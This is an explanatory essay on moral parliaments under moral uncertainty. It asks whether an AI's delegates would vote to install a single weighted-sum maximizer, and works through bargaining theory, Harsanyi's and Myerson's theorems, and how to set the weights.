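# Whether a moral-parliament AI would vote to replace itself with a single maximizer

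## Moral parliaments and the idea of voting for a successor

A moral parliament is a procedure for making decisions when the decision-maker does not know which moral theory is correct. In an imaginary assembly, delegates represent every theory that seems at all plausible, in proportion to how probable each seems. They bargain with one another and then vote on what to do. Philosophers developed the procedure for people, but the *Moral Uncertainty* page of an AI safety textbook suggests that AI systems could simulate a parliament of important moral views or stakeholders. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a prototype in which each delegate drafts an answer in line with its theory and rewrites the other delegates' answers to suit that theory, and then the delegates together judge which answer is best. They have tested only the judging. On morally contentious scenarios, the parliament's error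 measure was 57.3 percent lower than that of a baseline prompted with a single value. The parliament's prompts contained worked examples and the baseline's did not, so the examples may explain some of the difference.

The delegates in a moral-parliament AI could make a deal to replace the parliament with a single agent that has one fixed objective. They might vote for this if each expected to do better, by the standards of its own theory, than it would if the bargaining continued. That depends on what the delegates can expect from further bargaining and how much the new agent's objective would give each of them. Insects are a hard test case because there are so many of them and nobody is sure whether they feel anything.

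### Uncertainty about morality

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant meal out or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, enough to protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she may still not know whether she is morally obliged to give it away, and she could not find out by doing more research on bed nets.

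A credence is the probability that a decision-maker gives to a claim or a moral theory. Alice might have a credence of 60 percent in a theory on which she must donate and 40 percent in one that lets her dine instead. Decisions often depend on credences in both facts and moral theories. For example, a decision about how to treat a beetle may depend on whether it can suffer, which is a question of fact, and on whether its suffering matters as much as a person's, which is a moral question.

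Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, work through a case with four moral theories. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Three of her theories are versions of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. She has 40 percent credence in a version that counts only humans, 30 percent in one that also counts pigs but treats clams as negligible, and 10 percent in one that counts all animals. She has the remaining 20 percent in a rule against ever eating pork.

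If Kira follows the theory she finds most probable, she eats the pie. Newberry and Ord object that this rule depends on how one counts theories. Someone who is 90 percent sure of utilitarianism but divided equally between ten versions of it has only 9 percent confidence in each, and would have to follow egoism if it had 10 percent. If Kira instead picks the option most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, because theories with a combined probability of 50 percent allow it. She does so without considering how much is at stake on each theory.

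The rule with the most support in the recent literature is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Each theory assigns every option a number for how choiceworthy it is. The decision-maker multiplies each number by her credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes this as handling moral uncertainty the way expected value theory handles uncertainty about facts. Kira would probably choose the curry, since the theories that condemn the other dishes condemn them strongly. But the rule needs a common scale for comparing the wrong of eating a forbidden pork pie with the loss of a little pleasure, and no method for building one is widely accepted.

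### How the parliament votes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In the blog post *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) described it in a paragraph as a metaphor that he and Ord did not think was exactly correct. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and each delegate wants whatever their theory ranks highest. The delegates trade support across issues, so a small group can concede issues that matter little to it and win the few it considers vital. In Bostrom's example, a person assigns 10 percent probability to total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of happiness, and 90 percent to egoism. That person's parliament might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and spend the rest selfishly.

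Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under plurality voting, a theory with 51 of 100 seats would win every vote. Under proportional chances voting, its delegates face a 49 percent risk of losing to another theory's favourite, which gives them a reason to seek compromise even with small minorities.

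The delegates bargain and vote as if the lottery would decide, but the parliament then takes whichever option got the most votes. This keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk of drawing an option that almost nobody wanted. Newberry and Ord admit that real politicians would see through the trick, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. That stipulation looks harder to sustain in an AI, at least when the motion is to abolish the parliament, because delegates can't judge what they would lose without knowing how the parliament really decides. If a theory has 10 of 100 seats, its delegates would expect from the lottery to win one disputed vote in ten, when they would win none against a solid bloc of 90.

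Newberry and Ord think lentil curry is the most plausible outcome for Kira because no delegate strongly objects to it. They present this as a reasonable assessment rather than a derivation, and it is open to doubt. Linguine is the first choice of 30 delegates, the second choice of the 40 who prefer the pie, and permissible to another 20. The ten delegates who represent the clams' interests would need something to trade, and they have very little in a parliament that meets only to decide a single dinner.

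### Utilities, weights and fallbacks

Judging whether delegates would give up such a parliament requires a few terms from decision theory, which one small example can illustrate. A parliament has 60 percent credence in a theory that only people matter morally and 40 percent in a theory that only other animals do. For simplicity, each theory has one delegate, who casts all its votes. The two delegates must fund one of three projects.

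| Project | Value to the human delegate | Value to the animal delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 0 |
| Animal shelter | 0 | 10 |
| Rabies vaccine for dogs | 7 | 7 |

The numbers in the table are utilities. A utility measures how good an outcome is according to one delegate's theory, so the hospital has a utility of 10 for the human delegate. When the outcome is uncertain, we calculate expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A coin toss between the hospital and the shelter has an expected utility of 5 for either delegate.

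A maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value of one fixed objective. If the objective were the human delegate's utility alone, the maximizer would build the hospital. The objective can also be a sum of the delegates' utilities, each multiplied by a number called a weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the hospital scores 6, the shelter 4 and the vaccine 7, so the maximizer vaccinates the dogs.

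The fallback is what each delegate gets if they reach no agreement and the parliament carries on. Each would then vote for its own favourite, and because they believe a lottery decides the vote, the human delegate could expect 6 and the animal delegate 4. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no change to it would benefit one delegate without harming another. The vaccine is Pareto-optimal, but the fallback lottery isn't because both delegates do better with the vaccine.

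If the vaccine had been worth only 4 to each delegate, no pair of weights would have led a maximizer to choose it, because the hospital or the shelter would always have scored higher. Newberry and Ord argue more generally that maximizing a weighted total tends to favour options that are extreme by somebody's standards, and that at least some parliaments would settle on compromises that no weighted total recommends. The argument is somewhat weaker where the delegates can agree on a real lottery, since a coin toss between the hospital and the shelter would give each of them 5 in expectation, more than the 4 they would get from the vaccine.

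### How insects swamp a weighted sum

Suppose spraying a field brings people a benefit of 1,000 units and kills ten million insects. A decision-maker has 99 percent credence in a theory that counts only people, and 1 percent in a theory that counts the same benefit but subtracts one unit for every dead insect. Weighted by credence, spraying scores 1,000 minus 0.01 times 10,000,000, or −99,000. The decision-maker therefore doesn't spray, despite being 99 percent sure that spraying would do good. The answer would change only if credence in the insect theory fell below one in ten thousand.

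This is swamping, in which one group's interests dominate a decision because the group has so many members. It is a form of what philosophers call fanaticism, which Baker defines roughly as improbable possibilities dominating our decisions. Large numbers or extreme stakes for each individual can produce fanaticism. Newberry and Ord give an example with both, a theory on which killing any animal, including the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a human, even if the killing is unintended. Someone who maximized expected choiceworthiness could end up following that theory in almost every decision, including whether to walk across a lawn, despite having hardly any credence in it.

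The parliament is meant to guard against this. A theory's power in it depends only on the theory's credence. At 1 percent, the insect theory gets one seat in a hundred, whether the field holds ten million insects or ten billion, and its delegate gains no extra votes by treating every motion as a catastrophe. The delegate can still bargain, perhaps by supporting the others on everything else in return for a less harmful pesticide. They might well accept if the choice of pesticide mattered little to their own theories.

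### Settling on one goal for good

A moral parliament that assigns seats by probability, regardless of stakes, can choose badly when the delegates have nothing to trade. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online thread that tried to make the model precise, imagined a parliament with only one decision to make. One theory ranks option A vastly below option B. The other ranks A slightly above B and is slightly more probable, so A wins, which the participant thought was a terrible result. Another participant replied that the delegates might negotiate before they know which decisions they will face, and agree on a function that covers all possible decisions. The model does not obviously forbid this. In a comment reprinted in the thread, Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but said that he and Ord had not defined how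 the parliament sets its agenda.

Newberry and Ord reach a similar idea through voting theory. If three theories each hold a third of the seats and rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B, then two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A parliament that votes on one choice at a time can therefore cycle among the options. It can also make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series, because delegates cannot concede now in exchange for a later decision that matters more to them. These problems shrink as the parliament decides more matters together and disappear if it decides everything at once, but a person who tried to foresee every choice of a lifetime would never finish. An agent with an objective doesn't have to, because it can apply the objective to choices that nobody foresaw.

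The proposal that a moral parliament settle on one goal came up in 2014, in a comment on Wei Dai's LessWrong essay *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, published that October. Dai imagined a utilitarian and an egoist who trade resources according to how large the universe turns out to be, and argued that delegates in a moral parliament would make similar trades with their votes. The commenter replied that if the parliament can make deals, it could just as well choose one goal and follow it permanently, which would end its moral uncertainty, at least formally. The goal would have to respond to facts that come to light later, because a deal that lets the use of resources depend on new discoveries is better than one that fixes it in advance.

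The parliament's successor is the agent or fixed rule it would install in its place. The commenter's condition distinguishes a successor with a fixed objective from one with fixed behaviour. A maximizer with the earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would keep them for good, but it might spray a field one spring, when the evidence suggests that insects feel nothing, and leave it unsprayed the next, after better experiments suggest that they do feel something. A rule to spray every field on the first of May would fix the behaviour. Delegates who expect to learn anything about insects would have little reason to vote for that rule, but might have good reason to vote for the maximizer.

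Moral arguments differ from facts here, because a parliament can redistribute its seats when the decision-maker's credences in the theories change, while the maximizer has no step at which a new argument could alter its weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its objective is also a weighted sum, the form in which one percent of credence decided the fate of a whole field. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives reasons to expect that form from any group that chooses consistently and respects its members' unanimous preferences. A parliament that adopted such a successor would be relying on the weights alone to do what its seats had done.

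## Checking whether every delegate gains from a successor

The delegates can bargain afresh at every decision, strike one agreement that covers every decision they will ever face, or install a maximizer with fixed weights that chooses as decisions come up. Bargaining afresh is the fallback. Each delegate works out the expected utility of each arrangement under their own theory, and has a reason to vote for a successor only if they expect more utility from it than from the fallback.

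The comparison is easiest under shared beliefs, the case in which all delegates use the same probabilities about facts and differ only in values. Those facts include which decisions lie ahead. (Delegates who disagreed about facts would want weights that respond to the evidence.)

### What a parliament loses by taking decisions one at a time

The online discussion *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives an example with two delegates, x and y, and three possible outcomes. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

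| Outcome | Value to x | Value to y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

Option A gives one delegate a utility of 4 and the other 0, C does the reverse, and B gives each delegate 1. Half the time the choice is between A and B, and half the time it is between B and C. A rule that protects the worse-off delegate picks B each time, so each delegate gets 1. A rule that maximizes the sum never picks B, because B totals 2 while A and C each total 4. Under that rule, each delegate gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an expected utility of 2. Before they know which choice they will face, both delegates therefore prefer the rule that maximizes the sum.

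Proportional chances voting falls between the two. Suppose the delegates have equal numbers of seats. When the choice is between A and B, x votes for B and y votes for A, so the lottery gives x an expected value of 0.5 and y 2.5. When the choice is between B and C, these values swap. Each delegate therefore expects an average of 1.5 across the two kinds of decision. Bargaining within a single vote can't improve this for both delegates, because any change in the odds of A and B that helps one hurts the other. They can both gain only by trading across the two choices. Compared with always getting B, x gives up 1 by conceding A and gains 3 when y concedes C.

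They might manage this trade without a successor. If x conceded A today, y could return the favour when the choice was between B and C. But by then y would already have benefited, and would do better by voting for B. If the parliament bargains afresh at every decision, y's only reason to keep the deal is that y may need x's help again. That may be reason enough for a delegate who expects hundreds more votes. The case for a binding arrangement is therefore strongest when important votes are rare, or when one delegate has to make all their concessions first.

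Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give an example with recognisable moral theories. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. Under the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but funding extinction prevention is far better than giving to the homeless. Under the common-sense theory, giving to the homeless is slightly better, but letting two die is far better than killing one. In the table, the utilitarian theory's value comes first.

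| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Fund homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt settle the conflict with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics. It multiplies the parties' gains over the fallback and picks the option with the highest product. In their version, a theory's credence determines how much its gain counts in the product. If Jenny applies this rule to her two choices separately, she tosses a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected value on each theory is 0, the average of its four values. If she applies the rule to both choices at once, she lets two people die and funds work on extinction, which has a value of 9 on each theory.

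Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining. There is no single right way to set the scope of a decision, and nobody can consider everything at once, so a usable method should give much the same answer whether the scope is narrow or broad. A maximizer with equal weights does so here. If it considers only the question of killing, it lets two die, because killing is much worse under the common-sense theory and only slightly better under the utilitarian theory. If it considers only the money, it funds work on extinction. It reaches 9 for each theory even though it makes the two choices separately. This works because, under both theories, the value of the donation doesn't depend on who has died. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse overall than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

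### How much to decide at once

Newberry and Ord argue that voting on every decision separately would be wasteful, but that nobody could work through a single decision covering everything. They settle on the common-sense approach of convening the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly well-defined options.

That may work for a person who occasionally consults an imaginary parliament. It works less well for an AI that makes many small choices whose effects accumulate. Spraying one field may seem trivial to every delegate, but a thousand such decisions determine whether a region has any insects left. A parliament that dismissed each decision as too small to debate would never consider their combined effect on the insects.

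Newberry and Ord attribute the difficulty to the parliament's protection against fanaticism, because seats assigned without regard to stakes don't indicate which delegates ought to concede. They think some drawback of this kind is almost unavoidable, and cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling uncertainty about facts must be reckless about small chances of enormous stakes, be too timid about them, or produce circular preferences.

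With a maximizer, the delegates avoid the dilemma by making their concessions once, when they agree on the weights that determine the trades. But they lose the parliament's protection against swamping, and a delegate who represents a small population would have to consider that loss when estimating what the successor would give them.

### Why the successor would use a weighted sum

A weighted sum does well in both examples, but they might be special cases. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is general. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) states its premises in terms of prospects, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes. Each individual ranks prospects by expected utility, and so does the group. The group also respects unanimity. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, the group must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher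 if it is also better for someone. Under these premises, the group must rank prospects by a sum of the individuals' utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the proof with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Ann has a 50 percent chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50 percent chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent between the lotteries. By unanimity, the group must be indifferent too. Suppose the group assigns zero value to both getting coconuts. Half the value of pleasing both people must then equal half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. The value of pleasing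 both is therefore the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

Someone who cares about equality might object that the first lottery is better because it never leaves one person happy and the other disappointed. This objection has some force in a society but less in a moral parliament, where delegates vote according to their own theories. Any theory on which equality between people matters already includes that equality in its utilities, and no delegate also wants all the theories to do equally well.

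The premise that the group maximizes expected utility is easier to doubt. A commenter in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem imagined six people who all want the same indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die to decide who gets it seems fair. But a group that prefers the die roll to giving the slice to any particular person prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximizer can do. The theorem therefore gives the delegates no reason to want a maximizer. It applies only if they have already decided that their successor will maximize the expected value of something, and it shows that this must be a weighted sum of their utilities.

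It also barely restricts the weights. The original post in that discussion used a weaker form of unanimity, and its author conceded that a group could satisfy it by adopting one member's preferences and ignoring everyone else's. The stricter form in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk excludes weights of zero but allows a weight of one in a million.

The economist Roger Myerson derived a weighted sum without assuming that the group has preferences over lotteries. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), he considered rules that pick one result from all those a group could achieve. He proved that a rule that is linear and always picks a Pareto-optimal result must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum.

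Under a linear rule, if the delegates will face one of two decisions but don't yet know which, each can expect the same utility whether they apply the rule now, to a plan covering both decisions, or wait and apply it to the one that arises. The example with A, B and C shows that protecting the worse-off delegate isn't linear. If the delegates wait, they choose B in either case and each gets 1. If they plan in advance, they choose A in the first case and C in the second, because this raises the lower of their two expected utilities to 2. Maximizing the sum gives each an expected utility of 2 whether they wait or not.

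Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, a weaker condition under which nobody ever loses by agreeing early. The theorem also requires Pareto optimality and that removing options the rule would not have picked doesn't change its choice. Every rule that meets these conditions is either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian parliament could therefore do without a maximizer if it settled its whole future in advance, but its delegates would be worse off for every decision it left until later. Under a linear rule, leaving decisions until later would make no delegate worse off, so none would have a reason to hurry or delay a motion. This matters in a parliament whose founders never defined how it sets its agenda.

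A later paper, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022), shows that for two parties, a rule satisfies linearity and a weak form of Pareto optimality exactly when it is utilitarian and breaks ties in an egalitarian way. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, finds that neither the Nash solution nor its best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* replaces one of Nash's assumptions with a weak form of linearity. The resulting rule maximizes the sum of the parties' gains, with each gain measured as a proportion of the largest that party could have had. So a parliament that bargains by Nash's rule at each decision does not already choose as a maximizer would, and installing one would change what it does.

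### The geometric argument for weights

A policy here is a plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. The example with A, B and C has four policies without lotteries.

| Policy | x expects | y expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1 | 1 |
| A over B, and C over B | 2 | 2 |
| Whatever x prefers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Whatever y prefers | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The four policies are points on a graph with x's expected utility on the horizontal axis and y's on the vertical axis. If the delegates may also choose among the policies by lottery, the available results fill the four-sided shape that has these points as its corners. The Pareto-optimal results lie along the shape's upper right boundary, which runs from y's favourite policy to the corner at (2, 2) and then to x's favourite.

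Since the shape has no dents, a ruler can be laid against any point on that edge with the whole shape on one side. The ruler's slope gives a pair of weights, and the point it touches maximizes the weighted sum. With equal weights, the ruler touches only the corner at 2 and 2, and this stays true as it tilts until one delegate's weight is three times the other's. Beyond that, it touches only the favourite policy of the delegate with the larger weight.

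In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove that when any number of parties build an agent to act for them, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. They also prove that any policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive. If a party's weight is zero, the agent might harm that party without benefiting anyone. If the parties share their beliefs about facts, the agent can keep the same weights throughout, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

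The proof needs lotteries because, without them, a compromise could be Pareto-optimal without maximizing any weighted sum, like the dog vaccine when it was worth only 4 to each delegate. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) says the agent must be able to generate some random numbers before it receives any input, use them to pick one policy, and keep to that policy from then on. If a parliament could not bind itself to the result of such a draw, it could not assume that every Pareto-optimal compromise maximizes some weighted sum.

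This argument requires weaker assumptions about the delegates than Harsanyi's or Myerson's does. It assumes only that they don't want to waste anything, by their own standards, across the whole future. They don't have to want their successor to maximize expected utility or care about when it decides.

### What a Pareto-optimal policy needs to run it

The delegates therefore have good reason to commit to a Pareto-optimal policy, but they may not need a maximizer to carry it out. In the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, a commenter asked whether a parliament's choices would reduce to maximizing a weighted sum. Another replied that a Pareto-optimal choice will match one that maximizes some weighted sum, but that the parliament may have reached it by an entirely different computation. Calling the parliament a maximizer because its choices match would be like calling every program that outputs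 a whole number greater than 1 a program for multiplying primes.

For x and y, a standing rule would be enough if it chose A when the options are A and B, and C when they are B and C. The parliament could bind itself to that rule without replacing itself. The maximizer becomes useful when a new option D appears, because it can score D, which the standing rule cannot do. This advantage grows with the number of unforeseen decisions, which would be large for an AI.

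To score D, however, the maximizer needs a value for D under each theory. A parliament needs less information because it can treat each delegate as a black box that produces decisions, as the commenter who drew the comparison with primes also pointed out. That helps when nobody knows how to express all the theories as numbers assigned to the same set of outcomes. Kira's rule against pork, for example, is easy to consult but hard to express as a number. A parliament that replaced itself before anyone had solved this problem would give its successor an incomplete objective.

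A parliament can keep its delegates and still maximize by using range voting, in which each delegate scores every option and the option with the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord observe that maximizing expected choiceworthiness corresponds to a parliament that votes this way, provided that the delegates score honestly and make no deals. The parliament could therefore turn itself into a maximizer by changing its rules. However, its delegates would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their scores, and a successor that computed the scores itself would avoid that problem.

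### Delegates who would do better by carrying on

A policy can be Pareto-optimal and still leave a delegate worse off than the fallback. Always doing what x prefers is Pareto-optimal, because y could gain only if x lost. But it gives y 0.5, and y could expect 1.5 if the parliament continued with equal seats. Myerson's theorem doesn't exclude such a policy, because the rules he studied have no fallback. Pivato (2007) draws this distinction in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*. A bargain needs everyone's consent, so it has to give each party at least what they would have without it.

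Pivato also describes conditions under which everyone would consent to maximizing the sum. People must choose a single rule for all their future bargains before they know what those bargains will be, and each expects to be on either side equally often, as vendor or customer, landlord or tenant. The rule that maximizes the sum then gives each person the best average result, so they all choose it.

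Delegates in a moral parliament don't change sides in this way. The delegate for insects will never have to represent the farmers. Delegates can expect their gains and losses to even out only if the decisions happen to be balanced, as they are for x and y when the two kinds of choice are equally common. If nine choices in ten were between A and B, maximizing the sum would give y an expected 3.6 and x an expected 0.4, less than the 0.7 that x could expect from voting by lottery with equal seats.

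Changing the weights doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the two kinds of choice are equally common again, but x has 80 of the 100 seats. The lottery then gives x an expected 2.1 and y 0.9. A maximizer with equal weights would give each of them 2, so x would vote against it. If x's weight were more than three times y's, the maximizer would always do what x prefers, which gives y only 0.5, so y would vote against it. At exactly three times, the policy that gives each delegate 2 and the policy of always doing what x prefers score the same. No maximizer that sticks to one of the four policies gives both delegates more than they expect from the lottery.

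They could instead toss a coin to decide which of the two maximizers to install. With a fair coin, x could expect 2.25 and y 1.25, so both would gain. A similar case came up in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem. One agent wants 90 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants it turned into staples, and each has a 30 percent chance of winning if they fight. Both would welcome a lottery that gave each a 50 percent chance, but a maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its outcomes. One participant suggested tossing the coin first, then building a maximizer to suit the result. The participant who had raised the problem agreed that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the agents have to work out the right lottery themselves and the maximizer carries out only one part of it.

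That is no reason for a delegate to vote against the motion, because delegates vote before the toss, based on what they can expect from it. This holds only if they can't predict the result. The same participant warned that anyone who could tell from an AI's design that they were going to lose would want to study the design and then try to shut the project down. Similarly, a delegate who could predict losing the toss would vote against the motion.

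All of this assumes that continuing to bargain would waste something. If plurality voting decides the outcome and the delegates know it, x's 80 seats win every vote. The fallback is then 2.5 for x and 0.5 for y, which is Pareto-optimal. Any successor that gave y more would give x less, so x would have no reason to accept it. The parliament would replace itself only with an agent that did what x wanted.

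Where the lottery does decide, x and y still have to agree on the coin's odds. Both do better than the fallback if the chance of getting the maximizer that always sides with x is more than 20 percent and less than about 73 percent. Within that range, any change in the odds that helps x hurts y. Critch warns that parties who find this kind of bargaining too difficult are more likely to break off negotiations. If they did, the delegates would be back to voting on A or B.

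## Setting the successor's weights

Setting each delegate's weight equal to their theory's credence would make the successor maximize expected choiceworthiness, but it can leave a small delegation with almost nothing to gain from the replacement. A weight that matches the delegation's share of seats may get it little more from the successor than it could expect if the parliament continued.

Suppose the parliament has 90 percent credence in the theory that only people matter and 10 percent in the theory that only other animals do. The two theories' delegates must divide a budget between hospitals and animal shelters. Each delegate's utility is the square root of their cause's share of the budget, so returns diminish. The delegate for people gets 1 if hospitals receive everything, 0.5 if they receive a quarter, and 0 if they receive nothing. If x is this delegate's utility and y is the animal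 delegate's, the shares are x² and y², and the delegates can reach any nonnegative x and y with x² + y² ≤ 1. On a graph, these combinations fill a quarter of a disc, and the Pareto-optimal ones lie on its curved edge.

With weights of 0.9 for the human delegate and 0.1 for the animal delegate, the successor would give hospitals 98.8 percent of the money, for utilities of 0.994 and 0.110 respectively. If the delegates kept the parliament and drew lots for the whole budget, they could expect 0.9 and 0.1. Both do better with the successor, but the human delegate gains nine times as much. The animal delegate can hold out for more because the deal needs its consent.

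### The weights that a bargain implies

The Nash bargaining solution, which picks the policy with the highest product of gains over the fallback, is one way to decide how much more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of the theory's credence, so here the product is

(human gain)^0.9 × (animal gain)^0.1

Maximizing this product is the same as maximizing its logarithm, which is 0.9 times the logarithm of the human gain plus 0.1 times the logarithm of the animal gain. A small increase in a gain raises its logarithm by roughly the increase divided by the gain. Near the bargain, then, each extra unit of a delegate's utility adds their credence divided by their gain. Suppose some other policy had a higher sum of utilities under those weights. The delegates could mix a little of it into the bargain and raise the product, but the product was already as high as it could go. The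 bargain therefore maximizes a weighted sum in which

weight = credence ÷ gain over the fallback

If the budget would go unspent without a deal, the fallback is (0, 0) and the bargain is (0.949, 0.316), which gives hospitals 90 percent of the money and shelters 10 percent. Dividing 0.9 by 0.949 and 0.1 by 0.316 gives weights of 0.949 and 0.316, or 3 to 1. So a successor needs weights of 3 to 1 to divide this budget in proportion to the credences, which are 9 to 1.

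In a parliament that votes by lottery, the fallback is (0.9, 0.1), which already favours the human delegate. If both gains have the same exponent, the bargain is about (0.957, 0.289), and the weights are about 3.3 to 1. If the credences are also used as exponents, they count twice, in the fallback and in the exponents, and the ratio of the weights nearly doubles.

| Method | Human delegate | Animal delegate | Weights | Hospitals' share |
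|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights equal to credences | 0.994 | 0.110 | 9 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Nash, fallback (0, 0), credences as exponents | 0.949 | 0.316 | 3 to 1 | 90% |
| Nash, lottery fallback, equal exponents | 0.957 | 0.289 | 3.3 to 1 | 91.6% |
| Nash, lottery fallback, credences as exponents | 0.987 | 0.160 | 6.2 to 1 | 97.4% |

The example comes from *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, though the hospitals are added here. A participant there mistakenly gave (0.98, 0.16) as the bargain for a fallback of (0, 0). Raising the first gain to the ninth power and multiplying by the second gives about 0.13 at that point, but 0.20 at (0.949, 0.316). The mistaken figures are close to the bottom row of the table, so the participant may have kept the lottery as the fallback by accident. The mistake also led the participant to wrongly conclude that equal bargaining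 from the lottery gives the less probable theory more. In this example, the animal delegate gets slightly less that way, 0.289 instead of 0.316.

### Choosing the exponents and the fallback

The case for equal exponents is that the lottery already reflects the seats. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, also use equal exponents, but with a different fallback. Each theory's delegate gets a share of the resources in proportion to the theory's credence and may spend or trade it. For the hospital budget, this fallback is already the 90/10 split, and no trade could improve on it for both delegates.

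A drawback of equal exponents is that the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the human theory comes in two versions that agree about everything relevant, with 45 percent credence and one delegate each. The product now includes the human gain twice and the animal gain once, so the animal delegate's utility falls from 0.289 to about 0.24, even though nobody has changed their mind. When the credences are the exponents, the split makes no difference, because two human gains, each raised to the power 0.45, multiply to one raised to the power 0.9. Merging delegates who always agree would remove exact duplicates, but theories that agree about nearly everything would still cause the same problem.

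*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers duplicates among agents in distant parts of the universe who might cooperate without communicating. If three parties share a surplus and two of them want the same thing, Nash's rule gives the pair two thirds of it, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them half. That counts against using Kalai–Smorodinsky in a parliament, because with (0, 0) as the fallback it would split the hospital budget evenly, however many seats each side had.

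Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that when the bargaining is only a metaphor, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if it failed. They suggest several candidates for this fallback, including the lottery, the worst result for each theory, and doing nothing. But if the motion fails in an AI that actually runs a parliament, the parliament will go on voting, and the delegates can estimate what they would get from that.

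The choice of fallback matters because a bad enough one can decide the outcome in favour of a theory with hardly any credence. Suppose two delegates favour different options, each worth 1 to its supporter and 0 to the other delegate, and one delegate's theory has 1 percent credence. If the fallback is worth 0 to that delegate and anything below −99 to the other, the bargain with credences as exponents selects the 1 percent delegate's favourite with certainty. The fallback is so bad for the other delegate that they accept an option worth 0 to them. The problem doesn't arise if the fallback is the parliament's own lottery, which would give the other delegate 0.99. But a delegate who could make the fallback worse for everyone else would gain by doing so, which is a good reason to enforce the ban on blackmail that Bostrom wanted.

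The weights also depend on which decisions the delegates consider. A ratio of 3 to 1 suits the hospital budget, but another decision would offer different gains and so require different weights. The successor needs a single set of weights for every decision it will ever make, so the delegates have to estimate their gains across all of them. They don't need to foresee every option, but a badly wrong estimate would permanently leave a delegate with the wrong weight.

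### Putting the theories on a common scale

A 3 to 1 ratio of weights is meaningful only once each delegate's utilities have a fixed scale. Multiplying all of a delegate's utilities by ten changes neither its preferences nor their relative strengths. But if the animal delegate's utilities ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the successor would need weights of 30 to 1 to spend the money in the same way.

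Weights that come from a Nash bargain adjust automatically to the scale of each delegate's utilities. If a delegate's utilities are ten times larger, so is their gain, and dividing by the gain makes the weight ten times smaller. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as protection against fanaticism, since a delegate can't get more influence by calling everything ten times as important.

Delegates who wanted to use the credences as weights would first have to agree on a common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* illustrates the difficulty with an example in which Alice chooses between coffee and tea and Bob chooses between beer and vodka. We can't tell from their preferences alone whose choice matters more. Moral theories raise the same difficulty. Total utilitarianism can recommend halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population,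 and average utilitarianism forbids it. Neither theory contains a way to compare the mistake of making this change if average utilitarianism is right with the mistake of not making it if total utilitarianism is right.

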